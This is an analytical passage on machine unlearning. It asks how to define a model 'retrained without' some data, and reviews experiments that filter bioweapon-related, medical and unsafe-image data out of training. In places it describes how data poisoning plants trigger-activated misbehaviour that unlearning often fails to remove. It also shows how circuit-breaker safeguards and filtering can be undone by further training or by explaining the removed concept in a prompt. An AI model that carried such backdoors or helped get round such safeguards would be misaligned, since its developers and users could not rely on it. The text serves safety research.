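In one example, Bob lives with nine relatives, and everyone knows that if one of them catches a certain contagious disease, all ten do. An attacker asks a database how many people at Bob's address have it, so the true answer is either 0 or 10. A standard way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, which hides a change of one in the count. But with ε = 1, the noise is usually around 1, and an attacker who guesses "infected" whenever the answer exceeds 5 is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

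Deleting Bob's record changes the possible answers to 0 and 9, which are almost as easy to tell apart, so anyone who knows how the disease spreads can still find out whether Bob had it. The group form of the guarantee, which multiplies ε by the number of records, could protect all ten people together if the noise were large enough. But someone would have to know that these ten records belong together, and the database does not record who infected whom.

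Kifer and Machanavajjhala also consider a social network in which Bob introduces his friends to one another. Deleting his account removes his own connections but leaves the friendships that formed because of him, some of which would not exist if he had never joined. Kifer and Machanavajjhala distinguish between removing a person's record and removing the effects of that person's participation in the events that produced the data.

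Retraining on D∖S leaves every other record as it was, including those that would have been different or absent if the deleted record had never existed, so it does not recreate a world without that record. Likewise, if Spiderman had never existed, later comics, films and costumes would have looked different, but nobody can work out what they would have contained. A model trained on D without the pictures of Spiderman still learns from a culture he influenced.

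### Abilities that almost any data can teach

An ability can depend on so much of the data that hardly anything falls outside its full concept set. Detecting edges in images is an example, which Triantafillou and colleagues exclude from their definition. Nearly every photograph contains edges, so a network can learn to detect them from almost any large collection, and removing any thousand photographs would make no difference. If the full concept set contained every picture with an edge, the retain set would be almost empty and the reference would be a model with practically no training.

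The definition is therefore useless at both extremes. The reference for City 50337 is the original model, because no example states the fact, while the reference for edge detection is close to an untrained model, because almost every example shows the ability. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that removing such an ability may require a different definition.

Mathematical reasoning probably lies somewhere between the two. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to find which documents it comes from. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions asked for simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution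 of a linear equation.

For 55 per cent of the factual questions on the smaller model, and 30 per cent on the larger one, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents. For the mathematical questions it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for those questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or code that calculates a slope.

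Each document also usually mattered less for the mathematical answers than for the factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, whereas the documents that helped with factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. These results suggest that the models had learned general procedures from many documents and were not looking up solutions.

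A developer could respond by deleting every document that explains how to calculate a slope. This might weaken that skill, since the documents' influence was fairly specific to each type of problem, but mathematical reasoning covers far more than slopes. Computer code was heavily over-represented among the influential documents for all the mathematical tasks, so a developer trying to delete everything relevant would have to decide whether code counts as mathematics. Deleting it would also damage the model's ability to write code, which the developer did not intend to remove.

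Ruis and colleagues did not retrain either model without these documents, so they cannot show that no document was essential. They also examined only a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data, and only problems the models could already solve reliably. In a smaller check, they removed influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The influence scores therefore identify documents that matter, at least in fine-tuning.

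### A listed set of records that taught a general skill

The difficulty with mathematical reasoning so far has been identifying the data. Yoon and colleagues consider a case where the data are known exactly. A developer trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model, although that company forbids this. The model gets better at mathematics in general, and the developer must later remove the unauthorised solutions.

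Here the forget set is a list of files, so the retrained reference is well defined. But the files affect far more than the model's answers to the problems they solve. Suppose the model scores 65 per cent on a new mathematics test and a model retrained without the files scores 50 per cent. Successful deletion should then lower the score to about 50 per cent. A developer who only trained the model to refuse the problems in the files could report that it had forgotten all of them, even though it still scored 65 per cent on the new test.

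Yoon and colleagues accept this loss of ability as a consequence of the definition. If 15 points of the model's score come from the unauthorised solutions, deletion must lower the score by 15 points, however useful the lost ability is. A method that preserved those points might be valuable for other purposes, but it would not have removed the files' influence. A score of 20 would also be wrong, because the retrained model can still do a good deal of mathematics.

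They recommend testing for such effects with problems from outside the forget set and comparing the results with those of a retrained model or the best available substitute. If the files came late in training, a checkpoint saved just before the developer introduced them might serve as that substitute. In the usual check that a model remains useful after unlearning, by contrast, a higher score is always better.

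Data poisoning raises the same issue. An attacker plants a few examples that train a model to misbehave in response to a certain trigger, and the harm appears on inputs outside the planted examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour, even though the forget set consisted entirely of the planted examples. Asking the models to reproduce those examples would not have revealed the failure.

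The company whose solutions the developer copied might go further and ask that the rival model lose the skill itself, arguing that the skill was stolen. The list of files does not define that request. If the developer had also licensed a similar collection of solutions from somebody else, the retrained model might score 64 per cent instead of 50. Deleting the unauthorised files would then lower the model's score by one point, and the developer would have to remove data it had the right to use in order to take away the rest of the skill.

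## Why one request allows many different retrained models

Suppose a company had a search tool that could list every text and image with any connection to Spiderman and describe exactly what each contains. To retrain a model without him, the company would still have to decide which connections count, how much of each item to remove, and what to train on instead. Each decision changes the retrained model.

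### Where the concept ends

Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how a developer can remove too little or too much. Removing all the in-copyright images of him leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, from which a model can still learn what he looks like. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but the model would lose far more than intended. Bogen and colleagues describe drawing a line between these extremes as difficult and possibly arbitrary, but anyone who wants to judge an unlearning method against a retrained model has to draw one.

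Private requests are ambiguous too. Someone who wants their photographs removed might mean only pictures of them alone, or also family photographs, or every picture with them in the background. A request about chemistry could be read very broadly. Bogen and colleagues point out that a school chemistry course contains enough information to work out the formulas of toxic molecules, so a developer who removed everything that could lead to such a formula would have to remove school chemistry.

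For text, Yoon and colleagues give the example "forget Stephen King", which could refer to facts about his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of adaptations. A review of the film *The Shining* may retell much of his novel without mentioning his life. The review could stay in the training data if King wanted privacy, but would have to be removed if the aim was for the model to forget his stories.

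Even for a single fact, it is unclear how much a model should forget. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who knows that the tower is in Paris can recover the forgotten fact from that sentence. A guidebook page about the tower might therefore belong in the forget set.

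Yoon and colleagues argue that a formal map of how facts relate would not settle such cases by itself, because someone would still have to choose which facts are in scope, which of their consequences count, and how far a deletion should spread. The training data do not determine these choices, just as they did not determine which of several minimal deletion sets to remove for Camila's child.

### How much of each document to remove

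Once the company has drawn a boundary, it has to decide what to do with documents that are only partly inside it. Here is an invented report from a local newspaper:

"The Halloween parade left the library at six. Tom Hale came as Spiderman, the hero who got his powers from a spider bite, and climbed the railings outside the bank. Dr Ahmed, at the first-aid tent, said that real spider bites rarely need treatment. The high street reopened at nine."

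| What the company removes | What else the model loses | What remains of Spiderman |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report | The parade, the road closure and the medical advice | Nothing |
| The sentence that names him | Tom Hale and the railings | A faint hint in the doctor's reference to "real" spider bites |
| The word "Spiderman" | Almost nothing | A hero with powers from a spider bite, whose costume suits climbing |
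| The name and the description of his powers | Almost nothing | Someone in an unnamed costume who climbs railings |

*Towards Efficient Target-Level Machine Unlearning Based on Essential Graph* (2024) describes a similar problem for training items that contain several things. Removing every item that contains the target also removes the other things in those items, but removing only the items that contain nothing else leaves the target in the mixed ones.

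Some researchers therefore prefer to work with smaller pieces. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that only certain words in a text carry the unwanted information, while the rest support the model's general language ability. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for facts in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. They use the example of a Wikipedia article on the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, which also mentions that the town of Rantzau is in Holstein. A model that forgets Wattenbach should still know where Rantzau is. For 100 people like him, they wrote 476 questions about the facts to forget and 1,826 about other people, places and things linked from the same articles. Deleting whole articles would remove evidence for both kinds of fact.

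Small pieces of text can also teach a model a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in those documents. A rule that removed only French documents would have missed those phrases, while one that removed every document containing a French phrase would have discarded a lot of English.

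Rathi and Radford also describe two ways to remove a word. The developer can keep the word in the text the model reads but not train the model to predict it. The text still makes sense, but the model may learn something about the word from its context, such as that people dressed as Spiderman climb things. Or the developer can replace the word with a marker, which prevents this but means the model learns from broken sentences. An instruction to "remove the word" is therefore ambiguous, and the choice between removing whole documents and removing single words also measurably affects what a model can do.

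### What takes the place of the removed text

The formula for the retrained reference, A(D∖S), can give different models depending on how the training procedure A is described. Suppose the training set has 100 billion tokens and the company removes 2 billion. If the procedure is "go through the data once", the new model trains on 98 billion tokens. If it is "train on 100 billion tokens", the company has to repeat 2 billion of the remaining tokens or find new text. Both descriptions fit the original run equally well. Adding new text goes beyond the formula, since that text was never in D, but a developer might reasonably do it to avoid mistaking the effects of shorter training for the effects of forgetting.

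Even the order of the examples can affect the retrained model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of retraining without certain rows. One is to remove the rows and run the same algorithm on the rest. The other is to repeat the original run exactly, except that the deleted rows contribute nothing. In experiments with a 160-million-parameter language model, the two methods produced different models for every deletion pattern tested. The paper does not treat either as generally better. The first suits someone who wants to know what an independently retrained system would be like, and the second suits someone who wants to replay and audit a training run.

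This ambiguity affects listed records as well as concepts, so the standard definition has always relied on some conventions. It is less serious for listed records because both versions leave out exactly the rows that someone asked to delete.

The company could also rewrite the text as if the concept did not exist. Triantafillou and colleagues mention this kind of reference for model editing, a related task that replaces one fact in a model with another. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the reference could be a model trained from scratch on text that puts it there. But unlike an edit, a request to forget doesn't specify a replacement, so the developer has to invent one.

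In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) did this kind of rewriting. They had GPT-4 suggest a generic substitute for each distinctive expression in the Harry Potter books. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They used the rewritten passages to adjust an existing model, but a developer could also train a new one on them.

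Their method initially created inconsistencies within single sentences. It taught the model to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon", and the model's own writing became inconsistent until they corrected for this. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that invented replacement facts can increasingly contradict one another as their number grows, and that some methods generate each fact without checking it against the others. For example, one rewritten page might give Stephen King's birthplace as Ohio and another as Texas.

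### Missing the books, or a world without them

Careful checking could remove the contradictions, but someone would still have to decide what the rewritten text should say. If Spiderman had never existed, Tom Hale might have gone to the parade as a pirate, and the doctor might not have mentioned spider bites.

Eldan and Russinovich's paper implies two different retrained models. They say they aim to approximate a model retrained on everything except the Harry Potter books. But they suggest the model should continue "Harry Potter studies" with "art" or "the sciences", as a model that did not know who Harry Potter was might do. A model that had missed only the books would still have read reviews, jokes and encyclopaedia articles about them, and would very probably continue with "magic". The generic answers make sense only if Harry Potter is an unfamiliar name, as it would be if nobody had written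 the books.

The difference affects how one judges Eldan and Russinovich's results. After unlearning, their model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, but it still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools. They count the Hogwarts answer as a leak, while noting that such leaks reveal nothing beyond what Wikipedia contains. By their stated aim it is not a leak, because a model retrained without the books would have learned about Hogwarts from Wikipedia. They also consider forgetting the Wikipedia article an unwanted side effect, yet about a third of their unlearning text consisted of artificial discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about the books.

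Liu, Zhang and colleagues handle the question more explicitly. They imagine parallel universes in which Wattenbach had a different birth year and birthplace, and assume everything else stayed the same. To approximate this, they replace his name with someone else's, record what the model predicts, change the name back, and average the predictions over 20 such replacements. They then train the model to match the average.

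Their assumption is reasonable for a little-known historian, since few other texts would change if he had been born somewhere else. It would fail badly for Harry Potter, because other children's books, film reviews and tourism would have been different without him. Liu, Zhang and colleagues left celebrities out of their tests because information about them appears in so many documents and involves so many other people and things.

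Text written before a work appeared is a real record of a world without that work. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text from before a cutoff date and tests it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Such models generally predict descriptions of events less well when the events fall after their cutoff. The training data for a model like this contains nothing about Spiderman, who first appeared in 1962, unless it includes a misdated later document. But the data also leaves out television and the Second World War, so the model can't show what people would be writing today if only Spiderman were missing.

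Confusing these two questions could matter in court. Bogen and colleagues consider a company accused of copying an artist's work. The company might retrain its model without that work, show that the new model still produces something similar, and argue that the work was not the cause. They reject this argument because the remaining data may include other copies of the work, or pictures that other people based on it. Retraining without some of the artist's files therefore doesn't show what the model would produce if the artist had never made the work.

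### Eighteen references for one request

These choices multiply. Suppose the company wants a language model to forget Spiderman and allows itself only these options:

- It removes the comics and film scripts, all text that names or describes him, or all text about superheroes.
- It removes whole documents, passages or individual words.
- It trains for less time or fills the gap with unrelated text.

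This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, each with its own retrained model. Allowing rewritten text as well would raise the number to 27.

Some of the 18 models may behave almost identically. If the removed text is a tiny share of the data, for instance, replacing it may make little difference. Where the company draws the boundary around the text to remove is likely to matter much more. Removing only the comics and scripts would still leave thousands of reviews and fan pages about Spiderman in the training data, while a model trained without any text about superheroes would probably learn very little about him.

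The standard definition handles random variation between training runs by comparing distributions of models, but each of the 18 combinations has its own distribution. More training runs only give a more precise estimate of how far apart those distributions are.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the models retrained without the comics and scripts can name Spiderman's alter ego, Peter Parker, but only 5 per cent of those retrained without any text about superheroes can. With the values used earlier, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, a method that matches the first distribution must produce models that can give the name at least 81 per cent of the time. No such method can also match the second distribution, because that would require it to produce these models at most 5.6 per cent of the time.

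Combining all 18 distributions into one doesn't help either. The company would have to decide how much weight to give each, which the request also leaves open. The combined distribution would also set a target that nobody asking for a model to forget Spiderman would want. If the company gave equal weight to just the two distributions in this example, a successful method would have to produce models that know Peter Parker in about 47 per cent of its runs.

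### What a published rule settles

A defender of the retrained reference can reply that many useful definitions are partly conventional. The law has to set some age of adulthood, and that age would still be meaningful if it were a year higher. A developer could likewise publish a rule that fixes the boundary, the unit and the replacement text. Each request would then have one reference distribution, so the reference would no longer be undefined.

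Researchers already do this. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a test in which a model must forget the Harry Potter books but keep the Harry Potter FanWiki, an online encyclopaedia written by fans. They started from a model whose original training data did not include the books. They fine-tuned one copy on both the books and the wiki, and another, their retrained reference, on the wiki alone. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct ones:

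| Questions about | Model trained on both | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| The books | 59.4 | 28.9 |
| The wiki | 66.9 | 74.5 |

Because the rule is public, anyone can rebuild the reference and compare a new method with it. For instance, the reference scored 28.9 on the books, which shows that gradient ascent's score of 0 was not perfect forgetting. Gradient ascent also scored 0 on the wiki, which the model was supposed to remember.

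But the reference retrained under this rule plainly hasn't forgotten Harry Potter, since it answers questions about the wiki better than the model trained on both. A publisher who objects only to the use of the novels' text might accept this result, while someone who wants the character gone would not. Lee and colleagues kept the wiki to test whether a model could preserve related knowledge. Another team could publish a rule that removes the wiki too, and its reference would be just as easy to reproduce.

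*RWKU* (2024), a benchmark for forgetting 200 famous people, uses questions instead of documents to separate what a model should forget from what it should keep. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) explains that some of these questions test closely related facts outside the intended scope, which the model should still know. This makes scores comparable between methods, but the benchmark's creators decided which related facts to protect. The benchmark also has no retrained model, so nobody can check whether retraining on any retain set would produce the pattern of answers that scores highest.

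The comparison with the age of adulthood also requires someone with the authority to set a rule for everyone, as a legislature does for that age. Bogen and colleagues note that current deletion laws tend to have similarly concrete limits, such as the data linked to a user's account. Training data usually carry no such labels, and no law specifies how much of a newspaper report belongs to the concept of Spiderman. If developers write their own rules, they can also pick one after seeing the results. A method might fail against 17 of the 18 references and pass against the last, which its developer could then declare the standard. *Unlearning at Scale* asks researchers to name their target before they measure how exactly they have met it.

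Researchers can still draw some conclusions without agreeing on a rule. If none of the 18 retrained models can recite a page of dialogue from the comics, a model that still recites it after unlearning has failed by every standard. But if the model knows who Peter Parker is, whether it has failed depends on the rule. Someone who rejects a rule because its retrained model still knows too much about Spiderman is already judging by what the model knows, and retraining does not determine how much knowledge is too much.

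## What models retrained on filtered data know and can do

The company's 18 references for Spiderman are imaginary, but developers have run the same kind of experiment on other topics. They use a classifier or a rule to remove material on a topic, which is known as data filtering, and then train a model from scratch on what is left. The resulting model is a retrained reference for whatever the filter removed. Developers usually do this for safety. If a model's parameters are public, anyone can undo safeguards added after training, so it is better if the model never learned the dangerous material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data filtering as an effective measure against some unwanted abilities.

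### Leaving out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that lacked specialised knowledge related to biological weapons but still knew ordinary biology. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and exercises.

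To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, then cut these down to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. A strict version removed every flagged document. A looser version passed them to a small classifier, which could return harmless ones to the training data. Both versions used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

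The strict filter removed 8.4 per cent of the web pages, about 35 million of 410 million. Many of these pages were probably harmless, since the blocklist includes general scientific terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". On two labelled test collections, the filter caught 98 per cent of the documents on the unwanted topics, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were about those topics. To replace the missing text, the researchers went through the remaining data slightly more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

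The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The original test was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when given only the four options, so the researchers dropped those questions. They also used a second format, in which the prompt leaves out the options and the model's answer is whichever of the four it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 per cent in either format.

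| Filter for web pages | Filter for final mixture | Options shown | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and comprehension, on which filtering did little or no harm. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown.

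Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers about the unwanted topics to contain false information, then trained filtered models on them. This often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. But the filtered models may also have learned real facts from general biology or from pages that the filter missed, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the scores.

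Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at the AI company Anthropic. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on data filtered for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. Accuracy on questions about these topics was 33.7 per cent without filtering and 30.8 per cent with it. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction because they measure from the 25 per cent that guessing would score. The filtered model therefore kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, although that lead was small. It did not do significantly worse on any of the tests of harmless abilities.

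Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy at recognising harmful documents was a poor guide to what the retrained model would know. The best classifier on test documents was a large language model that followed written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers combined the two to filter the training data, the retrained model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filtering. They suspect this happened because the test documents were artificial and too different from real web pages.

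Such results are hard to compare between developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documentation published with models often omits how much data the developer removed.

### Removing words instead of pages

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to compare document filtering with token filtering, which removes only the words about a topic. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

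The researchers measured how well each model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. It would need about one-thirtieth of the computation used to train the largest model with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used to train the largest model with token filtering, which replaced medical words with a marker. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. When the filters were adjusted to do equal damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology prediction than document filtering did.

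Both filters reduced scores on two sets of medical exam questions to about chance. On common health questions, the token-filtered model's answers were roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less. One filtered model generated the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Both of these 1.8-billion-parameter models are retrained references for "forget medicine", but they differ by a factor of more than 200 on the computation measure. The difference comes mainly from whether whole documents or single words are removed, which the request doesn't specify. It also doesn't specify how much to remove. Rathi and Radford tried removing from 3 to 50 per cent of the training tokens. Removing more made the models worse at medicine, but also at everything else.

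The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11 per cent of the time, and randomly changing a few more of its decisions made filtering much less effective. Even a classifier without errors would miss some of the data the researchers wanted to remove, because it flags words about medicine, while they wanted to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine. They note that some data can do this without containing medical knowledge, much as sentences can teach a grammatical rule without being examples of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an unsolved question whether models can acquire unsafe abilities from harmless data that passes a filter.

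A simple classifier that read the filtered models' internal calculations could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well as one applied to an unfiltered model, but it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate words they had trained on from words they had not. This made the token-filtered model easier to train to refuse medical questions. After some of this training, it refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects.

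### Zero according to which filter

The effect of the filter's definition is easier to see in image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on collections with different proportions of unsafe images, a category that included violence, nudity and hate. They then had each model generate 10,000 images from prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to produce unsafe results.

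When 9.6 per cent of the training images were unsafe, 26.4 per cent of the generated images were unsafe too. The rate was 20.6 per cent with the original collection, in which 1.2 per cent of the images were unsafe, and still 16.6 per cent with every flagged image removed. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1 per cent whatever the training data, so the remaining problem concerns people who deliberately ask for unsafe images.

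One explanation was that the classifier had missed some unsafe images. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the collection with a stricter filter that admitted an image only if four separate classifiers all considered it safe. They also built one from real web images, since the original collection consisted of synthetic pictures. By its own filter's definition, each of the following models trained on no unsafe images at all:

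| Training images | Number | Generated images judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, passed by all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Synthetic, passed by one classifier | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Real, passed by one classifier | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

The stricter filter removed another 14.7 per cent of the images but lowered the rate by only three percentage points. Only 1 per cent of the images that the first classifier passed were flagged by at least two of the other three. Friedrich and colleagues think this is too few to explain the unsafe output, and suggest that the model combines elements of individually safe images into unsafe ones. They did not identify the images responsible, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

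Like many such systems, the generator also used a separate language model to interpret the prompt, which they had not retrained and which had learned from unfiltered data. Replacing it with a text model that other researchers had modified for safety lowered the rate to 9.6 per cent. Part of that drop came from a difference in design, because an unmodified model of the same type gave 14.7 per cent. "Retrained from scratch on the retain set" is therefore ambiguous for a generator built this way. If the company retrained only the part that produces images, the language model could still contain information about Spiderman.

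The biology experiments also depend on how the filter was defined, though less obviously. O'Brien and colleagues say that they took the existing WMDP-Bio test as their target and did not try to settle which knowledge is acceptable. They drew the papers for their blocklist from a collection that includes the papers experts used to write the test questions, so the filter and the test may have the same gaps. If the collection missed some branch of the subject, a model could learn that branch from the remaining web pages and its score would not change.

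The filtered models can still serve as references. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered versions, with the same architecture and number of training tokens. Another team could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and measure how closely the result resembles a filtered one. That is a much firmer comparison than asking whether the model "seems to have forgotten". But it measures the distance to a model trained without pages that contained two terms from a particular list. A second reference for the same topic would be the model the researchers trained with a looser classifier setting, which removed only 0.94 per cent of the web pages, about a ninth as many as the strict filter.

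Filtering text by date takes less judgement than filtering it by topic, because it only requires knowing when each page was written. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on text from before 1931.

### Teaching the missing topic afterwards

Low test scores could mean that a model lacks some knowledge or that it has the knowledge but fails to use it. Training the model further and measuring how quickly its scores rise can help distinguish the two. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the unwanted topics. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

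The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of text on a topic. The circuit-broken models did slightly better than the filtered ones on the ordinary multiple-choice test, but further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored much of the circuit-broken models' biological knowledge. Training on the same articles made no difference to the filtered models, which is good evidence that they had never learned much of the material.

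In other experiments, filtering was far easier to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training data, measured in tokens, and trained models with up to about a billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered model needed further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That is too little text to teach much medicine, so the model was probably learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers. Predicting text is a different test from answering questions about it, and these models were much smaller than those in the biology experiments.

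Glarou and Jaggi then tried to make a model harder to teach than one that had never seen the documents. They trained on the filtered data as before, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents. The results for the largest models were:

| Training method | Increase in error on medical questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
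|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The middle column shows, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability each model assigned to the correct answers than an unfiltered model did, before any further medical training. Compared with filtering alone, suppression therefore made the model worse at medicine and about twenty times slower to catch up. Suppression had little effect on performance on general text, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions, as happened with ordinary filtering.

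A developer can thus make a model more ignorant of a set of documents than one that has never seen them, by training it to predict them badly. For someone worried about misuse, this suppressed model is better than the filtered one, but it is worse by the standard of the retrained reference because it is easy to tell apart from the filtered model. It has also been trained on the removed documents. If those were medical records that people had asked to have deleted, the developer would still have trained on their data.

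The effect of filtering also seems to depend on what the developer wants to remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. Compared with unfiltered models, these were only slightly harder to train to comply with harmful requests, and they complied more readily when given examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. A tendency to be rude or to obey any request doesn't require precise information, so a model can learn it from almost anything.

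An artist's style may be closer to a tendency than to a fact. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator almost entirely on photographs. They started with a collection of natural photographs, removed those with captions that mentioned art, and used software to remove others that looked artistic. They inspected 10,000 of the remaining 9.1 million images by hand and found no paintings, but 0.7 per cent contained some art, mostly sculptures, installations and logos. At that rate, the full set would contain about 65,000 such images.

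They then trained a small add-on to the photograph-trained model for each of 17 artists' styles, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist. In a study with 42 participants, 76 per cent of responses favoured its imitations over those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on data that included a great deal of art, when Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. The comparison was unequal because only the photograph-trained model had been tuned on the selected paintings. Against a method that gave Stable Diffusion an example of the style to copy, the photograph-trained model won 31.5 per cent of the comparisons.

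That same copying method worked much less well on the photograph-trained model, scoring 0.22 for similarity, compared with 0.47 on Stable Diffusion. So leaving out art did reduce the ability to copy a style from an example without further training, though the model could still learn a style from a few dozen paintings.

Ren and colleagues also estimated which training images contributed most to particular results. For an imitation of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the small set. For imitations of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, they were ordinary photographs. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that the model built these styles partly from colours, shapes and scenes learned from photographs. Ren and colleagues conclude that keeping an artist's work out of the original training data may do little to protect the style, since anyone with a few examples can add it later.

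### Putting the concept back in the prompt

A user may not need to train the model at all. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe how a user can restore a forgotten concept by explaining it in the prompt. Their example uses six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. From these a model can form three concepts:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
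- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

Suppose a developer makes a model forget tigers perfectly by retraining it from scratch on data without a trace of them. The new model still knows about cats, size and stripes. A user can describe a big, striped cat to it without using the word "tiger" and then ask questions about that animal. The developer could prevent this by removing stripes from the data as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

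Shumailov and colleagues call this process "ununlearning". The term covers both knowledge a developer has removed and knowledge the model never had. They argue that ununlearning defeats even exact unlearning, because no method can remove a concept more thoroughly than never training on it. Their argument concerns developers who want to stop a model from doing something, and they explicitly exclude privacy requests. For the UK Biobank participants, the retrained model remains the right reference.

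The problem resembles the one with Camila's family, except that here the user supplies a premise. If P is the information that a user puts in the prompt, the condition for deep unlearning of a fact k becomes

k ∉ Ω((K∖U) ∪ P, R)

for every P that a user might provide. No choice of U can guarantee this. A user can always put k itself in the prompt, and even if the developer bans that, a definition built from permitted concepts may be enough. Like Dwork's proof about databases, the argument depends on knowledge that the user brings from outside.

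Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea. They had a language model write 1,000 difficult biology questions from summaries of scientific papers, then gave the questions to the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, so removing the topic from their training data had not stopped them from using new information about it. The circuit-broken models often failed to answer even with the summary, though further training on the topic removed this protection too.

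This test supports only part of the argument. Because the researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert to answer from the summary, the models mostly had to find the answer in a text, not build a concept from simpler ones. A user who has the summary could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model helps. It would be more serious if a user supplied a short description and the model worked out consequences that the user could not. The small models in the medical experiments seldom managed anything like this. They could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. Rathi and Radford expect that much more capable models might learn a missing subject from a few examples found by a search tool.

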